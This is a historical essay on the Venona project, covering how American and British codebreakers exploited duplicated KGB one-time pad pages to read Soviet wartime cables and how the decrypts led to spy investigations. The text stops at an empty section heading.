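# Venona: How Soviet Wartime Cables Were Read, and How William Weisband and Kim Philby Betrayed the Work

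## Soviet cables, their ciphers and the agencies that collected them

Venona was an American and British effort to read telegrams that Soviet embassies, consulates and trade offices exchanged with Moscow in the 1940s, mostly during the Second World War. It began in February 1943 at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, and ended in October 1980. *Venona Story* (2019), a booklet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), puts the number of translated messages at about 3,000. Many came from Soviet intelligence officers, and they exposed spies in the atomic bomb project, the US government and the British diplomatic service. Two Soviet agents with authorized access told Moscow about the work within a few years: William Weisband, a linguist at Arlington Hall, and Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer posted to Washington. The codebreakers were still able to read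 the old telegrams for three more decades, because the Americans already had copies that later changes to Soviet ciphers could not affect. Moscow could, however, warn its agents and protect its current messages. In 1948 the codebreakers lost access to Soviet military systems that they had only recently begun to read. Benson (1995), in an internal history for the NSA, attributes this loss to "probable espionage" at Arlington Hall.

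The name Venona dates only from the 1960s. Earlier code names for the work were Jade, Bride and Drug, but historians now call all of it Venona.

### How the telegrams travelled and who kept copies

Soviet missions sent bulky material, including most of the documents that agents supplied, by diplomatic pouch. In one cable the New York office of the KGB, the Soviet civilian intelligence service, told Moscow that fifty-six rolls of film from a single agent would follow by courier. Shorter and more urgent messages went by telegram, and in most countries the missions paid a commercial cable company to send the enciphered text. Benson and Warner (1996), in *Venona*, a volume of documents from the NSA and the CIA, report that Soviet missions in several American cities also had hidden radio transmitters, apparently for emergencies only. In London, however, the British government let the Soviet embassy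 run its own radio link with Moscow and even helped to set it up.

The Soviet services were therefore handing their secrets to foreign companies every day and relying on the cipher to protect them. The US Army had several ways of obtaining the enciphered messages. From 1939 it had a dedicated interception unit, with stations from New Jersey to the Philippines, which listened to the companies' radio circuits. The unit sought foreign diplomatic messages in general and picked up Soviet ones among them. A small station at Fort Sam Houston in Texas seems to have done most of the Soviet interception. Its operators could copy Morse but not teleprinter signals, and coverage was erratic.

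Photographing diplomatic messages at the cable companies gave the Army perfect copies. In January 1940 David Sarnoff, the head of the communications company RCA and a reserve officer in the Army's Signal Corps, agreed to take in an Army officer for six months "to pursue a course of study". Earle Cook, who worked under this arrangement in Washington and later became a general, recalled that the course of study was a cover. RCA supplied a safe room and equipment for photographing the messages that customers had filed. Benson found that similar operations took place in New York and possibly San Francisco.

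From 7 December 1941, cable companies had to give the US censor a copy of every international message. The surviving files hold censorship copies of KGB cables between New York and Moscow from 16 December. For reasons nobody has explained, coverage dropped off from the end of January 1942 until mid-May, and again for shorter periods that year. Benson presumes that the Army had cut back interception and photography because censorship seemed more reliable, which left nothing to fill the gaps. Hundreds of messages from the KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, are missing as a result. By late 1942, coverage was nearly complete on the lanes between the United States and Moscow (a lane is the traffic between two particular cities).

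Nobody at the Army's codebreaking service tried to solve the Soviet messages as they arrived. In 1930 and 1931 a congressional committee had subpoenaed the telegrams of Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, but first the Navy and then the Army had failed to read any of them. The later messages piled up. When the Army finally assigned two people to the problem in February 1943, it held several filing cabinets of messages, which Benson estimates was much less than half of what the Soviet missions had sent since 1939. By the end of 1944 it had eighteen cabinets and about 150,000 messages, and roughly 700,000 more arrived over the next five years.

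Britain had far fewer wartime Soviet cables than the United States. British codebreakers had worked on Soviet diplomatic and military traffic between the wars and had read the messages of the Communist International, Moscow's organization for directing foreign Communist parties. After Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, Britain stopped most of its work on its new ally's ciphers, although Benson's evidence suggests that the stop was slower and less complete than the official British history describes. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, remembered a room full of unsorted Russian traffic that his colleagues could do nothing with: "we just threw the lot away". It is unclear when this happened because part of the recording of his interview was erased. But in August 1945 an American liaison officer learned that the British held only three or four months' worth of Soviet diplomatic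 messages.

### Five users of one channel

From the outside, Soviet telegrams gave away little about who had written them. Trade messages carried the address of the Trade Ministry in Moscow. Everything else, including the reports of intelligence officers, carried the address of the Foreign Ministry, or of an embassy or consulate when it went the other way. Sorting by place, date and the look of the opening groups eventually showed five separate systems, each belonging to a single user. In descending order of volume, as NSA lists them, they were:

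- trade messages from Amtorg and the Soviet Government Purchasing Commission, mostly about Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime supplies to allies
- diplomatic messages on ordinary embassy and consular business
- KGB messages between Moscow and its residencies, as the KGB called its offices abroad
- GRU messages between the Soviet Army's intelligence staff and its attachés
- messages of the GRU's naval counterpart, usually called GRU naval.

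Trade accounted for more than half of the total, and one early analyst put it at almost three quarters. Espionage was thus a minority of the traffic, and for the first few years the codebreakers did not know that it was there. The balance between the intelligence services also shifted. In 1940 the GRU's New York office sent Moscow an estimated 992 messages against 335 from the KGB, according to Benson, but from 1941 the KGB sent more. (The KGB took that name only in 1954. During the war it was the NKVD and then the NKGB, and historians of Venona generally use the later name throughout.)

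### A codebook, then a one-time pad

The best description of how a Soviet clerk prepared a telegram comes from Igor Gouzenko, a GRU cipher clerk who defected in Ottawa in September 1945. Frank Rowlett, a senior American codebreaker, questioned him for several days at a lakeside cabin. The head of the GRU station would bring his notes to Gouzenko's office and write out a message in front of the clerk, but he could not keep a copy. After he left, the clerk turned the text into digits, enciphered them, and passed the result to the mission's communications officer, who numbered it and took it to the cable company.

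The clerk turned the text into digits using a codebook, a kind of dictionary that gave a four-digit group for each word or common phrase. Each of the five users had its own book, and the KGB's had room for 9,999 groups. Names and unusual words were not in the book, so the clerk spelled them out using a supplementary table. In the GRU's system, the group 7810 meant "begin spelling" and 91 meant "end".

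A codebook alone is weak protection because the same word always produces the same group, and with enough messages an analyst can start to guess which group means "to" or "Moscow". The clerk therefore took a string of random digits, which codebreakers call key or additive, and added it to the code groups digit by digit, dropping any tens. Suppose the codebook gives 3817 for some word and the next four digits of key are 6549. Then 3 plus 6 is 9, 8 plus 5 is 13, which leaves 3, and so on. The telegram carries 9356. The clerk in Moscow subtracts 6549 digit by digit, gets 3817 back and looks it up.

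The key came from a one-time pad, a booklet of random digits printed in two copies, one for the mission and one for Moscow. The KGB made the pads for every Soviet agency. Gouzenko described GRU pads of 35 or 50 pages, with 50 five-digit groups per page. Cecil Phillips, an Arlington Hall codebreaker who later helped Benson with his history, gives a figure of 60 groups per page in the account that Benson and Warner print. Clerks used the pages in order, and each telegram contained an indicator, a few digits that identified the page for the recipient.

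If the clerks use each page only once, nobody without the pad can read the message, however clever or well equipped. An eavesdropper who has 9356 from the example can suppose that the code group was 3817 and the key 6549, or that the code group was 0222 and the key 9134. Each of the 10,000 possible code groups fits with its own key, and since the key is random, no key is likelier than any other. In symbols, each digit of the telegram is c = (p + k) mod 10, where p is the code digit and k the key digit. If k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and is independent of p, then every value of c has a probability of one in ten whatever p is, so seeing c does not change the odds on p. Intercepting more messages does not help, because each is enciphered with fresh, unrelated key.

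This argument holds only if the key is random and each page is used for only one message. Benson lists three ways to break the system. An opponent could obtain the pads, of which there were hundreds of thousands. He could work out how the KGB generated the numbers and reproduce them, which nobody ever did. (Gouzenko believed that a machine with small balls picked the digits.) Or he could find that the Soviet side had misused the pads. Venona depended on this third way, because the KGB's printers had duplicated some pages in 1942.

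A stolen codebook is therefore of little use on its own. Finnish troops found a partly burned KGB codebook at the Soviet consulate in Petsamo in June 1941, and by the end of that year an agent in Berlin had reported that the Germans were trying to exploit a Russian codebook supplied by the Finns. The KGB nevertheless kept using the Petsamo book until late 1943, which Benson and Warner think was reasonable because the system's security depended on the pads. Even after Gouzenko brought out the plain text of some GRU telegrams and explained the system accurately and in detail, the Americans could not read the GRU's traffic.

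### The agencies and what they told one another

Arlington Hall had been a girls' school before the Army acquired it in 1942. The Army's codebreakers there belonged to the Signal Intelligence Service, which was later renamed the Signal Security Agency and, in 1945, the Army Security Agency. Their work passed in 1949 to a joint military body, the Armed Forces Security Agency, and in 1952 to the NSA, which still exists. The US Navy also had codebreakers, but in 1942 it left foreign diplomatic traffic to the Army. The British counterpart was the Government Code and Cypher School, famous for its wartime work at Bletchley Park and now called GCHQ.

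Codebreakers could produce the text of a cable, but other agencies had to find the people behind it. In the United States this was chiefly the job of the FBI, which had shared responsibility for domestic counterintelligence with the Army and Navy since a 1939 presidential directive. In Britain it was the job of the Security Service, MI5. Philby belonged to the Secret Intelligence Service, MI6, which gathered intelligence abroad and whose chief was also the nominal head of the British codebreakers.

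During the war the Americans and the British shared a great deal about German and Japanese ciphers but very little about Soviet ones. In 1941 the British gave a visiting American mission details of some Soviet army, air force and weather systems, and in early 1943 Arlington Hall sent London notes on Russian codes that had turned up in the messages of Japanese military attachés. But the US Army hid its work on Soviet diplomatic cables from the British until 1945. A 1943 agreement promised a full exchange on Axis military communications, but Benson points out that its wording let each side keep its Russian work to itself in good faith, and both did. From 1943 a covert British section worked on radio messages between Moscow and Communist partisans in occupied Europe, apparently without telling the Americans. At Arlington Hall the first two analysts on the Soviet problem shared a room, perhaps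 by accident, with only the British liaison officer, and they spoke in whispers.

This changed in the summer of 1945, when the Army authorized its representative in Britain to propose a complete exchange of Soviet traffic and techniques. On 15 August the head of GCHQ confirmed that cooperation would be "complete, though informal". By January 1946 the two countries had arranged to exchange all translations. A formal agreement, first called BRUSA and later UKUSA, followed on 5 March 1946. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* presents it as a reaffirmation of the wartime partnership. The two governments extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

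When Arlington Hall realized that some of the supposedly diplomatic cables were about espionage, it went back to an American-only rule, though in Benson's judgement "briefly and probably not very effectively". The Army cautiously told the FBI about the work in the late summer of 1947. By 1948 GCHQ had analysts working full time at Arlington Hall. The CIA, founded in 1947, got its official briefing only in 1953. Philby, the MI6 representative in Washington from 1949 to 1951, received summaries of the translations as part of his normal duties, years before most of American intelligence knew that they existed.

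## 1943 to 1946: how the cables were broken

Colonel Carter Clarke, who oversaw the Army's codebreaking from its intelligence staff, wanted Arlington Hall to keep working on every important foreign government, including allies, even while most of its people worked on Germany and Japan. The order to start on the Soviet cables came out of that policy. Benson found neither a document recording the order nor a date for it, but Frank Rowlett remembered the decision as more or less inevitable given Clarke's views. Clarke was thinking about the end of the war, and in May 1942 he had written that American delegates should go to "the peace table" with the fullest possible knowledge of what the other side wanted. Arlington Hall read its first Soviet intelligence cable more than a year after the last wartime conference.

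Gene Grabeel and Lieutenant Leonard Zubko began the work on 1 February 1943. Grabeel had been a schoolteacher in Virginia until a few weeks earlier. Zubko was an infantry officer with an engineering degree who knew Russian because his parents came from Ukraine. Rowlett told them to hide the project from their colleagues. He gave Grabeel no instructions about how to begin, so the pair first sorted the accumulated telegrams by lane and date.

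Arlington Hall got some clues from Japanese messages it was reading. Japan's military attachés in Europe were exchanging notes with Tokyo about Soviet ciphers, partly using material that the Finns had captured. On 29 January, three days before Grabeel started, Arlington Hall translated a circular in which Tokyo described at least five Soviet systems and explained, among other things, that the first group of a trade message contained the number of the key page. Benson thinks the translation may partly account for the timing of the project.

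Within two months the project stopped, and nobody told Grabeel why. William Smith, who later ran the Soviet section, said that Zubko had become too friendly with the British liaison officer who shared their room, but Benson found no document confirming this. The work resumed in about April under Ferdinand Coudert, a lawyer with a degree in Slavic studies. Five more women joined over the summer, several of them former teachers. By the autumn the unit was receiving about 2,500 messages a week. A staff survey found no idleness and few complaints, but it described the work so far as "negative in results" and suggested adding experts.

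### The pages that the KGB printed twice

The experts found a weakness in how the KGB had manufactured its pads. Each page of key should have existed in only two copies. After the German invasion of June 1941, the KGB's cipher centre produced a second pair of copies of some pages and bound them into other pads. Benson and Warner date this to a few months in early 1942 and put the number of duplicated pages at more than 35,000. One pair might go to the KGB's New York office and its headquarters in Moscow, and the other to the Soviet Government Purchasing Commission in Washington and the Trade Ministry. The clerks could follow every rule, using each page once and then destroying it, without knowing that somebody else was using the same digits.

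Nobody outside the Soviet services knows for certain why the centre did this. Benson suggests that it was under pressure from the rapid German advance. In July 1945 Cecil Phillips separately discovered that some trade clerks in early 1942 had enciphered the first page of a message normally, then used the same page of key for the second, running it backwards digit by digit. This affected about 4,000 pages and would fit a shortage of pads at that time.

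Lieutenant Richard Hallock, in peacetime a scholar of ancient Near Eastern languages at the University of Chicago, probably did the most to find the duplicated pages. He joined Coudert's unit on loan in the autumn of 1943. Arlington Hall's machine section punched the first five and last five groups of 10,000 trade messages onto cards and compared them. If two messages start with the same words and use the same key, their enciphered openings will match.

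Short agreements between messages can occur by chance, but long ones are unlikely to. Ten thousand messages make about 50 million pairs. Two random five-digit groups match once in 100,000 times, so about 500 pairs would match at any given position by chance. Two groups in a row would match only once in ten billion times, so even one such case among 50 million pairs would be unlikely, and Hallock had seven long agreements.

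The unit reported the result in mid-October 1943. Frank Lewis and Karl Elmquist, two other codebreakers on loan, then checked the messages before and after each of the seven and found that many of those matched too. This was the more important finding, because it meant that whole runs of key had gone to two users. The unit later found several thousand reused pages. In about half of the cases, the page had a different number in each pad, so the page numbers could not have revealed the matches.

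Lewis, Elmquist and another analyst, Carrie Berry, also have some claim to the discovery, and Benson does not credit any one person. The discovery was partly luck, because the 10,000 messages were mostly Washington trade traffic from 1942 and the first part of 1943. In Phillips's view, the same test a year later, on messages from late 1943 and early 1944, would have found nothing.

### What two messages on one page give away

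Suppose a trade clerk and a KGB clerk have copies of the same page, and the next four key digits on it are 7046 (all the digits here are invented). The trade clerk needs to send the code group 3512, and the KGB clerk needs to send 9338. Both add the key digit by digit without carrying.

| | Trade message | KGB message |
|---|---|---|
| Code group | 3512 | 9338 |
| Key | 7046 | 7046 |
| Digits sent | 0558 | 6374 |

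An analyst who suspects a match subtracts one telegram from the other, again digit by digit and without borrowing from the next column. 0558 minus 6374 gives 4284. Subtracting the original code groups, 3512 minus 9338, also gives 4284, because the shared key cancels out. In symbols, the telegrams are c₁ = p₁ + k and c₂ = p₂ + k, so c₁ − c₂ = p₁ − p₂ (all mod 10), whatever k was. The subtraction therefore removes the random key that made each telegram unbreakable alone.

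Ten thousand different pairs of code groups would give 4284, so the difference alone does not identify the pair. But an analyst who knows one group can work out the other. If trade messages of this type usually open with a phrase whose first group is 3512, the analyst can subtract 3512 from the trade telegram's 0558 to get the key, 7046. Subtracting the key from the KGB telegram's 6374 then gives that telegram's code group, 9338.

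A wrong guess also produces a KGB group. If the analyst tries 3612, the result is 9438, which might be a valid code group. To check, the analyst guesses a longer phrase. If the guess is right, the resulting groups will include some that are common in KGB messages, whereas a wrong guess will give groups that look random. If the analyst already recognizes 200 common groups out of the 10,000 possible ones, a random group will be one of these once in 50 times, and three random groups in a row will all be among them only once in 125,000. The process also works in reverse. When part of a familiar KGB phrase appears, the analyst can fill in the rest and so read a bit more of the trade message.

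Codebreakers at the time generally thought they needed at least three messages on the same page to solve a system like this, and Hallock spent months looking for a page the Soviets had used a third time. No such page existed, because the KGB had made only one extra set. Two were enough because the trade messages were so routine.

The first dull feature was how clerks split long messages. They sent them in parts of about 240 groups, and each part after the first opened in much the same way. The analysts noticed that two digits near the start were 01 for a long run of messages and later became 02. Genevieve Feinstein, the section's senior cryptanalyst, suggested that the clerk was citing the number of the previous part. She was right, and that number was visible on the outside of the earlier telegram. The code groups for numbers also had a built-in check against errors. Once the analysts understood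 it, they could write down the groups for about a thousand numbers almost immediately.

The codebreakers could therefore predict the first four code groups of a continuation message and subtract them from the enciphered text to get the first four groups of key on that page, even if they had not yet matched the page with another message. They did this for trade messages in bulk and punched the results onto cards. The card file, called the Hypothetical Additive Bank, was in effect an index to the openings of Soviet key pages.

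In April 1945 Samuel Chew, a former professor of English, moved to the section and found that trade messages listed goods and quantities in a regular order, with totals that had to add up. The analysts could now predict text in the body of a message as well as at its start. Benson ranks this among the most important contributions to Venona, because the KGB's New York messages mostly matched trade messages between Washington and Moscow, which were the most repetitive of all.

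### A warning reaches the KGB

William Smith, an encyclopedia editor in civilian life, took over the Soviet section in November 1943, when it had 34 people. From January 1944 it worked behind wooden screens about seven feet high, and Smith sat next to the only gap in them so he could watch everyone come and go. Staff learning Russian had to lock up their dictionaries at night and take down the maps of Russia. The KGB nevertheless seems to have heard about the work within months.

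The evidence for this comes mainly from Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for the KGB who went to the FBI in 1945. She said Lauchlin Currie, an economist on President Roosevelt's staff, had told his friend George Silverman that the United States was on the verge of breaking the Soviet code. Silverman belonged to a circle around Gregory Silvermaster, a government employee who ran a network of KGB agents. Bentley later dated the episode to the spring of 1944. She said she had passed the news to her KGB superior, a man called Bill, who wondered if it was a trap and told the network to find out which code was in danger. As far as she knew, the network never found out.

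Bentley had no documents, and Benson did not find the story in the decrypted cables. But a senior official who had worked closely with Currie told the FBI that Currie thought it wrong to break an ally's code and said he had "tipped off" the Russians. A second acquaintance remembered Currie saying that the United States had broken the Soviet code, but too vaguely to be a good witness. Currie denied having told Silverman, although in 1947 he admitted he might have heard about such work. Because Bentley and the official gave similar accounts, it seems likely that a warning of some kind reached Moscow.

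If so, it was wrong, because in the spring of 1944 Arlington Hall could not read a single Soviet diplomatic message and had no reason to expect to soon. Benson suggests that Currie had heard about some trivial Soviet military and police messages that the Army and Navy could read, or that he knew of the successes against Germany and Japan and jumped to a conclusion.

Rowlett also said that Clarke came to Arlington Hall sometime in 1944 with an instruction to stop work on Soviet diplomatic messages, which Clarke said came from Mrs Roosevelt, and then told him to carry on. Nobody has found any record of the instruction, and a connection with Currie is only a guess.

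### The change of 1 May 1944

On 25 April 1944 Moscow sent its KGB offices abroad a circular with new rules for the indicator, which identified the page of key. The rules took effect on 1 May.

Under the old system, the clerk had put a lightly disguised two-digit page number in the telegram. This was little use to an outsider, since every pad used the same page numbers. Under the new system, the clerk sent the page's first five-digit group of key in the clear and started enciphering with the second group. At the end of the message, the clerk added the next unused group of key, also in the clear. If a page began 20418 77305, the telegram would open with 20418, and the clerk in Moscow would look for the page that started with those digits.

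Arlington Hall already had a card index of the numbers that key pages started with. If 20418 was in the index, the KGB clerk was probably using a page that a trade clerk had also used.

It took the codebreakers six months to see this. Berry and others tried subtracting one group of a telegram from another, as they had done with earlier indicators, but this failed. In about October, Phillips and Lucille Campbell began working on the problem part-time. Phillips was 19 and had left a chemistry degree at the University of North Carolina to work at Arlington Hall. He had joined the Soviet section on 1 May, the day of the change. He and Campbell studied how the digits in the new groups were distributed, and in mid-November Feinstein looked at their results. She knew from Hallock's work that the KGB's key was not perfectly random and that its digits were unevenly distributed. She thought the new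 groups looked like pure key and proposed checking them against the card index.

Katurah McDonald and two clerks checked the matches. Agreement in one group could be a coincidence, so they took the next few groups of key from the cards and subtracted them from the KGB telegram. If the match was real, this would reveal the telegram's opening code groups. The same opening phrases began to appear in one New York message after another, and within days the section had found several hundred pages of reused key. Benson calls this the most important single break in the history of Venona.

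Phillips considered the new indicator the KGB's second greatest gift to Arlington Hall, after the duplicated pads. It is uncertain whether that spring's warning led to the change. The timing looks suspicious, because the change came at short notice and soon after Bentley's probable date for the warning. But it made little sense as a security measure, and the KGB, which controlled the ciphers of every Soviet agency, changed only its own. Benson suggests that the cipher staff may have wanted to tell Lavrenty Beria, the head of Soviet state security, that they had done something, though he also thinks they may well have had unrelated reasons.

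At this point the codebreakers thought the KGB traffic they had broken into was a medium-sized diplomatic system. They could remove the key from parts of some messages, but they still could not read them, because what remained was four-digit code groups from a codebook that none of them had seen.

### What captured codebooks contributed

A persistent legend about how the Americans got past this obstacle combines details from different stories, most of which are based on real objects and events. In the legend, the Americans used a burnt Soviet codebook. Some versions say it came from a battlefield and had a bullet hole in it, while others say Finnish officers sold it to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency.

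The burnt book was the KGB codebook from Petsamo. The Finns gave photocopies of it to the Germans. In late April 1945 an American and British team under Lieutenant Colonel Paul Neff reached a castle at Burgscheidungen in Saxony, where the German Foreign Ministry had one of its main codebreaking centres. They found the files intact and the staff waiting. The team removed the contents of 73 filing cabinets, including a copy of the KGB codebook, before Soviet troops took over the area. In June Lieutenant Oliver Kirby found a copy of a Soviet consular codebook, also from Petsamo, near Flensburg in northern Germany.

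The KGB had replaced the Petsamo book in late 1943, so it did not fit the messages Arlington Hall was about to read. The copy from the castle also went unrecognized for years. In March 1949 Meredith Gardner, the linguist who had reconstructed much of the newer book, and his British colleague Philip Howse noticed that the castle copy contained phrases such as "Personal to Viktor" and terms for informers and the recruitment of agents. They could tell it was probably a KGB book, but they had no messages to use it on. In December 1953 Chew and Phillips broke into the KGB's older messages by analysis, and the codebreakers then realized that the KGB had used this book to encode them. The book was a real help from then on, although half of it had burned.

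The supposed bullet hole was in a different book, which the Finns had captured from Soviet security troops on the Karelian front. Gardner did use this one to study how the Soviets laid out a codebook and what vocabulary they might include, although it was not the book for any of the Venona systems. He later told Robert Lamphere of the FBI that it came from a battlefield and had a bullet hole. Benson examined a photocopy and concluded that the round black mark on pages 86 and 87 was probably an ink blot.

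The OSS apparently bought Soviet code material from Finnish officers in Stockholm in late 1944, and the US government returned it to the Soviets on the orders of the Secretary of State. Benson found no sign that any of it had reached Arlington Hall, and the veterans he interviewed did not remember any.

NSA attributes the breakthroughs to "sweat-of-the-brow analysis", without any help from captured codebooks up to 1952. This is right about the cipher, and nobody at Arlington Hall ever saw the newer KGB book, but it is a little too strong for the whole effort. Gardner learned something from the Karelian book, and the intercepted Japanese messages, which drew on Finnish captures, had given Grabeel and Zubko a start.

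### Why most of the readable messages date from 1944

The Americans and the British were able to read only a minority of the KGB messages on file, and the share varied enormously from one year to the next. NSA gives these figures, which cover the whole life of the programme and include messages with long gaps:

| Year | KGB messages | Share read | Codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–41 | New York to Moscow | none | older |
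| 1942 | New York to Moscow | 1.8% (23 of nearly 1,300) | older |
| 1943 | New York to Moscow | 15% (just over 200 of about 1,300) | older until late in the year |
| 1944 | New York to Moscow | 49% | newer |
| 1945 | Washington to Moscow | 1.5% | newer |

The pattern is mainly due to the supply of duplicated key pages. A message was readable only where its key matched another message's key on file, and the rest was permanently "unrecoverable", in NSA's terms. Even in the best years, this ruled out most of the Soviet traffic. Only about 10 per cent of the messages Arlington Hall held at the end of 1944 involved any reused key, as did only about 2 per cent of those that arrived over the next five years.

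After the KGB printed the duplicated pages, pads could sit in a safe for years before a clerk opened them, and different offices used them up at different speeds. Trade clerks in Washington seem to have used many of their copies in 1942 and 1943, while the KGB in New York used few in 1942, more in 1943 and most in 1944. Some messages between the KGB's Canberra office and Moscow from 1945 to 1948 matched Washington messages of 1943. The very low figure for Washington in 1945 presumably means that the KGB office there had hardly any duplicated pages in its pads. The codebreakers read about half of the Washington messages of the GRU's naval counterpart from 1943 and none from any other year.

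Messages from 1944 were easier to read for two other reasons. From 1 May, the new indicator made matches much easier to find. NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of its internal history, reports that most of the decrypted KGB messages between the United States and Moscow were sent after that date, especially in the last seven months of 1944. The other reason was the newer codebook. The older one listed its code groups in scrambled order, so a group's number gave no hint of where its meaning came in the alphabet, and analysts made no headway with it until 1953. The codebreakers solved most of the solvable New York and Washington messages in the newer book between 1947 and 1952.

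### Gardner and the KGB's codebook

Meredith Gardner taught German and Spanish at the University of Akron before the war. Around 1937 he took private Russian lessons from a fellow student's grandmother. At Arlington Hall he worked on German and then Japanese messages, and he moved to the Soviet section in October 1945. He began working on the KGB's codebook in the late spring or summer of 1946.

Bookbreaking is working out what the code groups in an unseen codebook mean. It comes after the removal of the key, which took far more labour. Phillips estimated that bookbreaking made up less than 5 per cent of the American effort before 1950, while about three quarters went into fitting code groups into matched messages. He roughly estimated that each translation took as much as a year of one person's work. McDonald led most of this effort on the KGB messages, but Gardner had orders not to tell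 her or the other analysts who supported him what the messages contained.

By the summer of 1946 the analysts had stripped the key from enough text to identify about 2,000 code groups, although they were unsure of half. They knew the meanings of only about twenty. Gardner credited two colleagues, Alice Joys and Marie Meyer, with working out the first meanings, which included the months of the year.

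A bookbreaker looks at how often a code group occurs, where in a message it comes and which groups appear with it, then proposes a meaning. The next step is to try that meaning everywhere else the group appears. A match allowed a further test, because the code groups in the KGB message depended on those in the trade message on the same page of key. Both texts therefore had to make sense at every point, and if one did not, either the meaning or the code group was wrong.

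Gardner broke into the code through English text, which the KGB's clerks had to spell out with a supplementary table. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1946* (2023), a short calendar entry, describes how he identified the groups for "spell" and "end spell", which let him reconstruct the table. English text between those two markers was easier to guess than Russian, and each correct guess gave him more of the table's letters.

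Around 31 July 1946 he made out fragments such as "D", "F", "NOT" and "WI" in a New York message from August 1944. He took the passage to be "Defense will not win wars". His superiors then moved him to Bulgarian messages for three months. He returned on 4 November and in two weeks proposed meanings for 86 more groups, of which 82 turned out to be right. That brought the total to about 200, or 2 per cent of the book.

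He had broken the spelling table by 13 December, according to his unit's log. That day he also translated part of a message that the New York office had sent on 2 May 1944, the second day of the new indicator. It discussed that year's presidential election and predicted that Roosevelt would win a "slender majority of popular vote but lose election" because too many of his votes were in the South. The KGB had got this from the American Communist Party. The passage had no value for catching spies, but it was the first of any length that anyone outside the Soviet services had read in these messages.

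A week later, on 20 December 1946, Gardner read the end of New York message 1699, which the KGB had sent on 2 December 1944. It relayed somebody's list of seventeen "scientists who are working on the problem". They included Hans Bethe, Niels Bohr, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence, Emilio Segrè, Edward Teller and Harold Urey, all of whom had worked on the atomic bomb or the research behind it. The clerk had spelled the names by ear and garbled some of them. "John Newman" was presumably John von Neumann. "Werner Eisenberg" and "Strassenman" look like Werner Heisenberg and Fritz Strassmann, who were in Germany, so whoever drew up the list did not have an accurate roll of the American project.

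Gardner could not recover the earlier part of the message, and the part he could read did not identify the source. But in December 1944 the bomb was one of the most closely guarded secrets of the war, and a list like this had no place in ordinary embassy business. Gardner later recalled that William Weisband, the Soviet agent on the staff, was watching him as he worked out the names. Cover names in other messages would eventually lead the FBI to some of the spies, but for the moment Gardner had only a few fragments, each about two years old. Army intelligence heard about the translation and wanted to know more.

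## 1947 to 1950: from cover names to arrests

Howard Barkey, who handled decoded messages for Army intelligence, soon accused Gardner of withholding his results. Gardner thought the interest premature, because he could still read only scraps. In the spring of 1947, he partly read two New York messages from December 1944 in which the KGB had copied out long War Department papers. One was a top secret table of troop deployments and the other a secret plan for the size of the postwar Army. The KGB credited the papers to PILOT and ROBERT, two of the cover names, or false names, that it used in its telegrams for agents, officers, places and institutions.

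A major in Army intelligence found copies of both papers and gave them to Gardner. The papers showed that the KGB had a source close to the General Staff. They could also help with bookbreaking, because Gardner now knew what the unread passages had to contain.

### Gardner's reports reach the FBI

Gardner had no regular readers for individual translations, so he wrote a report to attract some. The 16-page report, which he finished in July 1947, listed about 75 cover names. By then he knew that TYRE was New York, SIDON was London and CARTHAGE was Washington, but people were harder to identify. The surest clue was a message in which the KGB had used a real name and a cover name together, usually because the cover name was new. In August 1944, for instance, the New York office asked Moscow for permission to recruit Vitalij Mamlyga, a ship-loading inspector, and said it would call him EM from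 then on. But Mamlyga was a Soviet citizen who had long since left the United States.

On 1 August Colonel Lester Forney, head of Army intelligence's security group, suggested real names for six of the cover names, but all six were wrong. He also advised Arlington Hall to watch for Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, the government employee whom Bentley had accused, and thought he might be the person called SERGEY. Silvermaster was actually ROBERT, the cover name discussed in the next entry of Forney's note.

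Carter Clarke took the problem to the FBI. He asked Wesley Reynolds, the Bureau's liaison officer with Army intelligence, for every Soviet cover name in its files, and hinted at the reason. Reynolds thought Clarke was taking a considerable risk, probably without his superiors' approval. Around 4 September Reynolds delivered about 200 names that the FBI had collected from defectors and other sources. NSA doubts that any of them matched those in Gardner's reports. One difficulty was that agents used one name with their contacts and had another in the cables. Bentley, for example, was "Helen" to her agents and "Good Girl" in the cables.

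The list did at least start a regular exchange. When Oliver Kirby, a senior officer of the Soviet section, first showed Reynolds some decrypts, Reynolds asked whether that was all, and Kirby told him they were just getting started. By August 1948 Gardner had written ten more reports, which included the texts of several dozen messages.

### The British share and the Canberra messages

Philip Howse, a GCHQ cryptanalyst, started work at Arlington Hall in 1947, in January by one account and on 5 May by another. Gardner had orders to keep his results from the British, the US Navy and later the CIA, even though Howse was working on the same messages. On 9 June Howse sent GCHQ a study explaining that one of the Soviet systems carried agents' reports and cover names. Yet in late October a lieutenant colonel at Arlington Hall wrote that nobody had told Howse about any significant material.

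That officer wrote because he now needed British help with the messages between Canberra and Moscow. The KGB's Canberra office went on using duplicated key pages into 1948. In his June study, Howse reported that the analysts could match Canberra traffic up to 12 April. The newest of it was therefore two months old, whereas the New York messages Gardner was working on were mostly from 1944.

Two long series of Canberra messages from early 1946 looked like copied documents. On 28 October 1947 the British liaison office in Washington told GCHQ that the messages seemed to come from a War Office publication and asked for the original. GCHQ replied on 17 November that it had traced the papers and was sending them, adding, "Wonderful job." Gardner and Howse then used the originals to work out more of the codebook, as Gardner could with the War Department papers.

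The find also meant that somebody in Australia was giving British planning papers to the KGB, and perhaps still had access to them. British investigators traced the leak to the Department of External Affairs in Canberra. Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, flew out in February 1948 and gave the Australian government a cover story about where the information came from. The United States stopped sharing classified information with Australia that year. In March 1949 the Australians founded a new security service, ASIO, largely to repair the damage. Most Venona cases concerned what agents had done during the war, but here the decrypts exposed a leak while the governments could still act on it.

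By March 1949 GCHQ had its own team of four working on the Soviet diplomatic systems, concentrating on Canberra. Hugh Alexander, a senior GCHQ cryptanalyst, told the liaison office that his people would need much more experience and manpower to be good at "a game which you have done superbly well". At least five more joined the team over the next year. Benson describes the work as divided along national lines, with Howse and GCHQ taking the Commonwealth traffic and Gardner taking New York. Early in 1948 Arlington Hall had also begun officially giving GCHQ New York messages that seemed to have a British connection. At the end of 1948 it asked for help with a source who had passed British diplomatic telegrams to the KGB in Washington. The source turned out to be the diplomat Donald Maclean.

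### How Gardner and Lamphere worked

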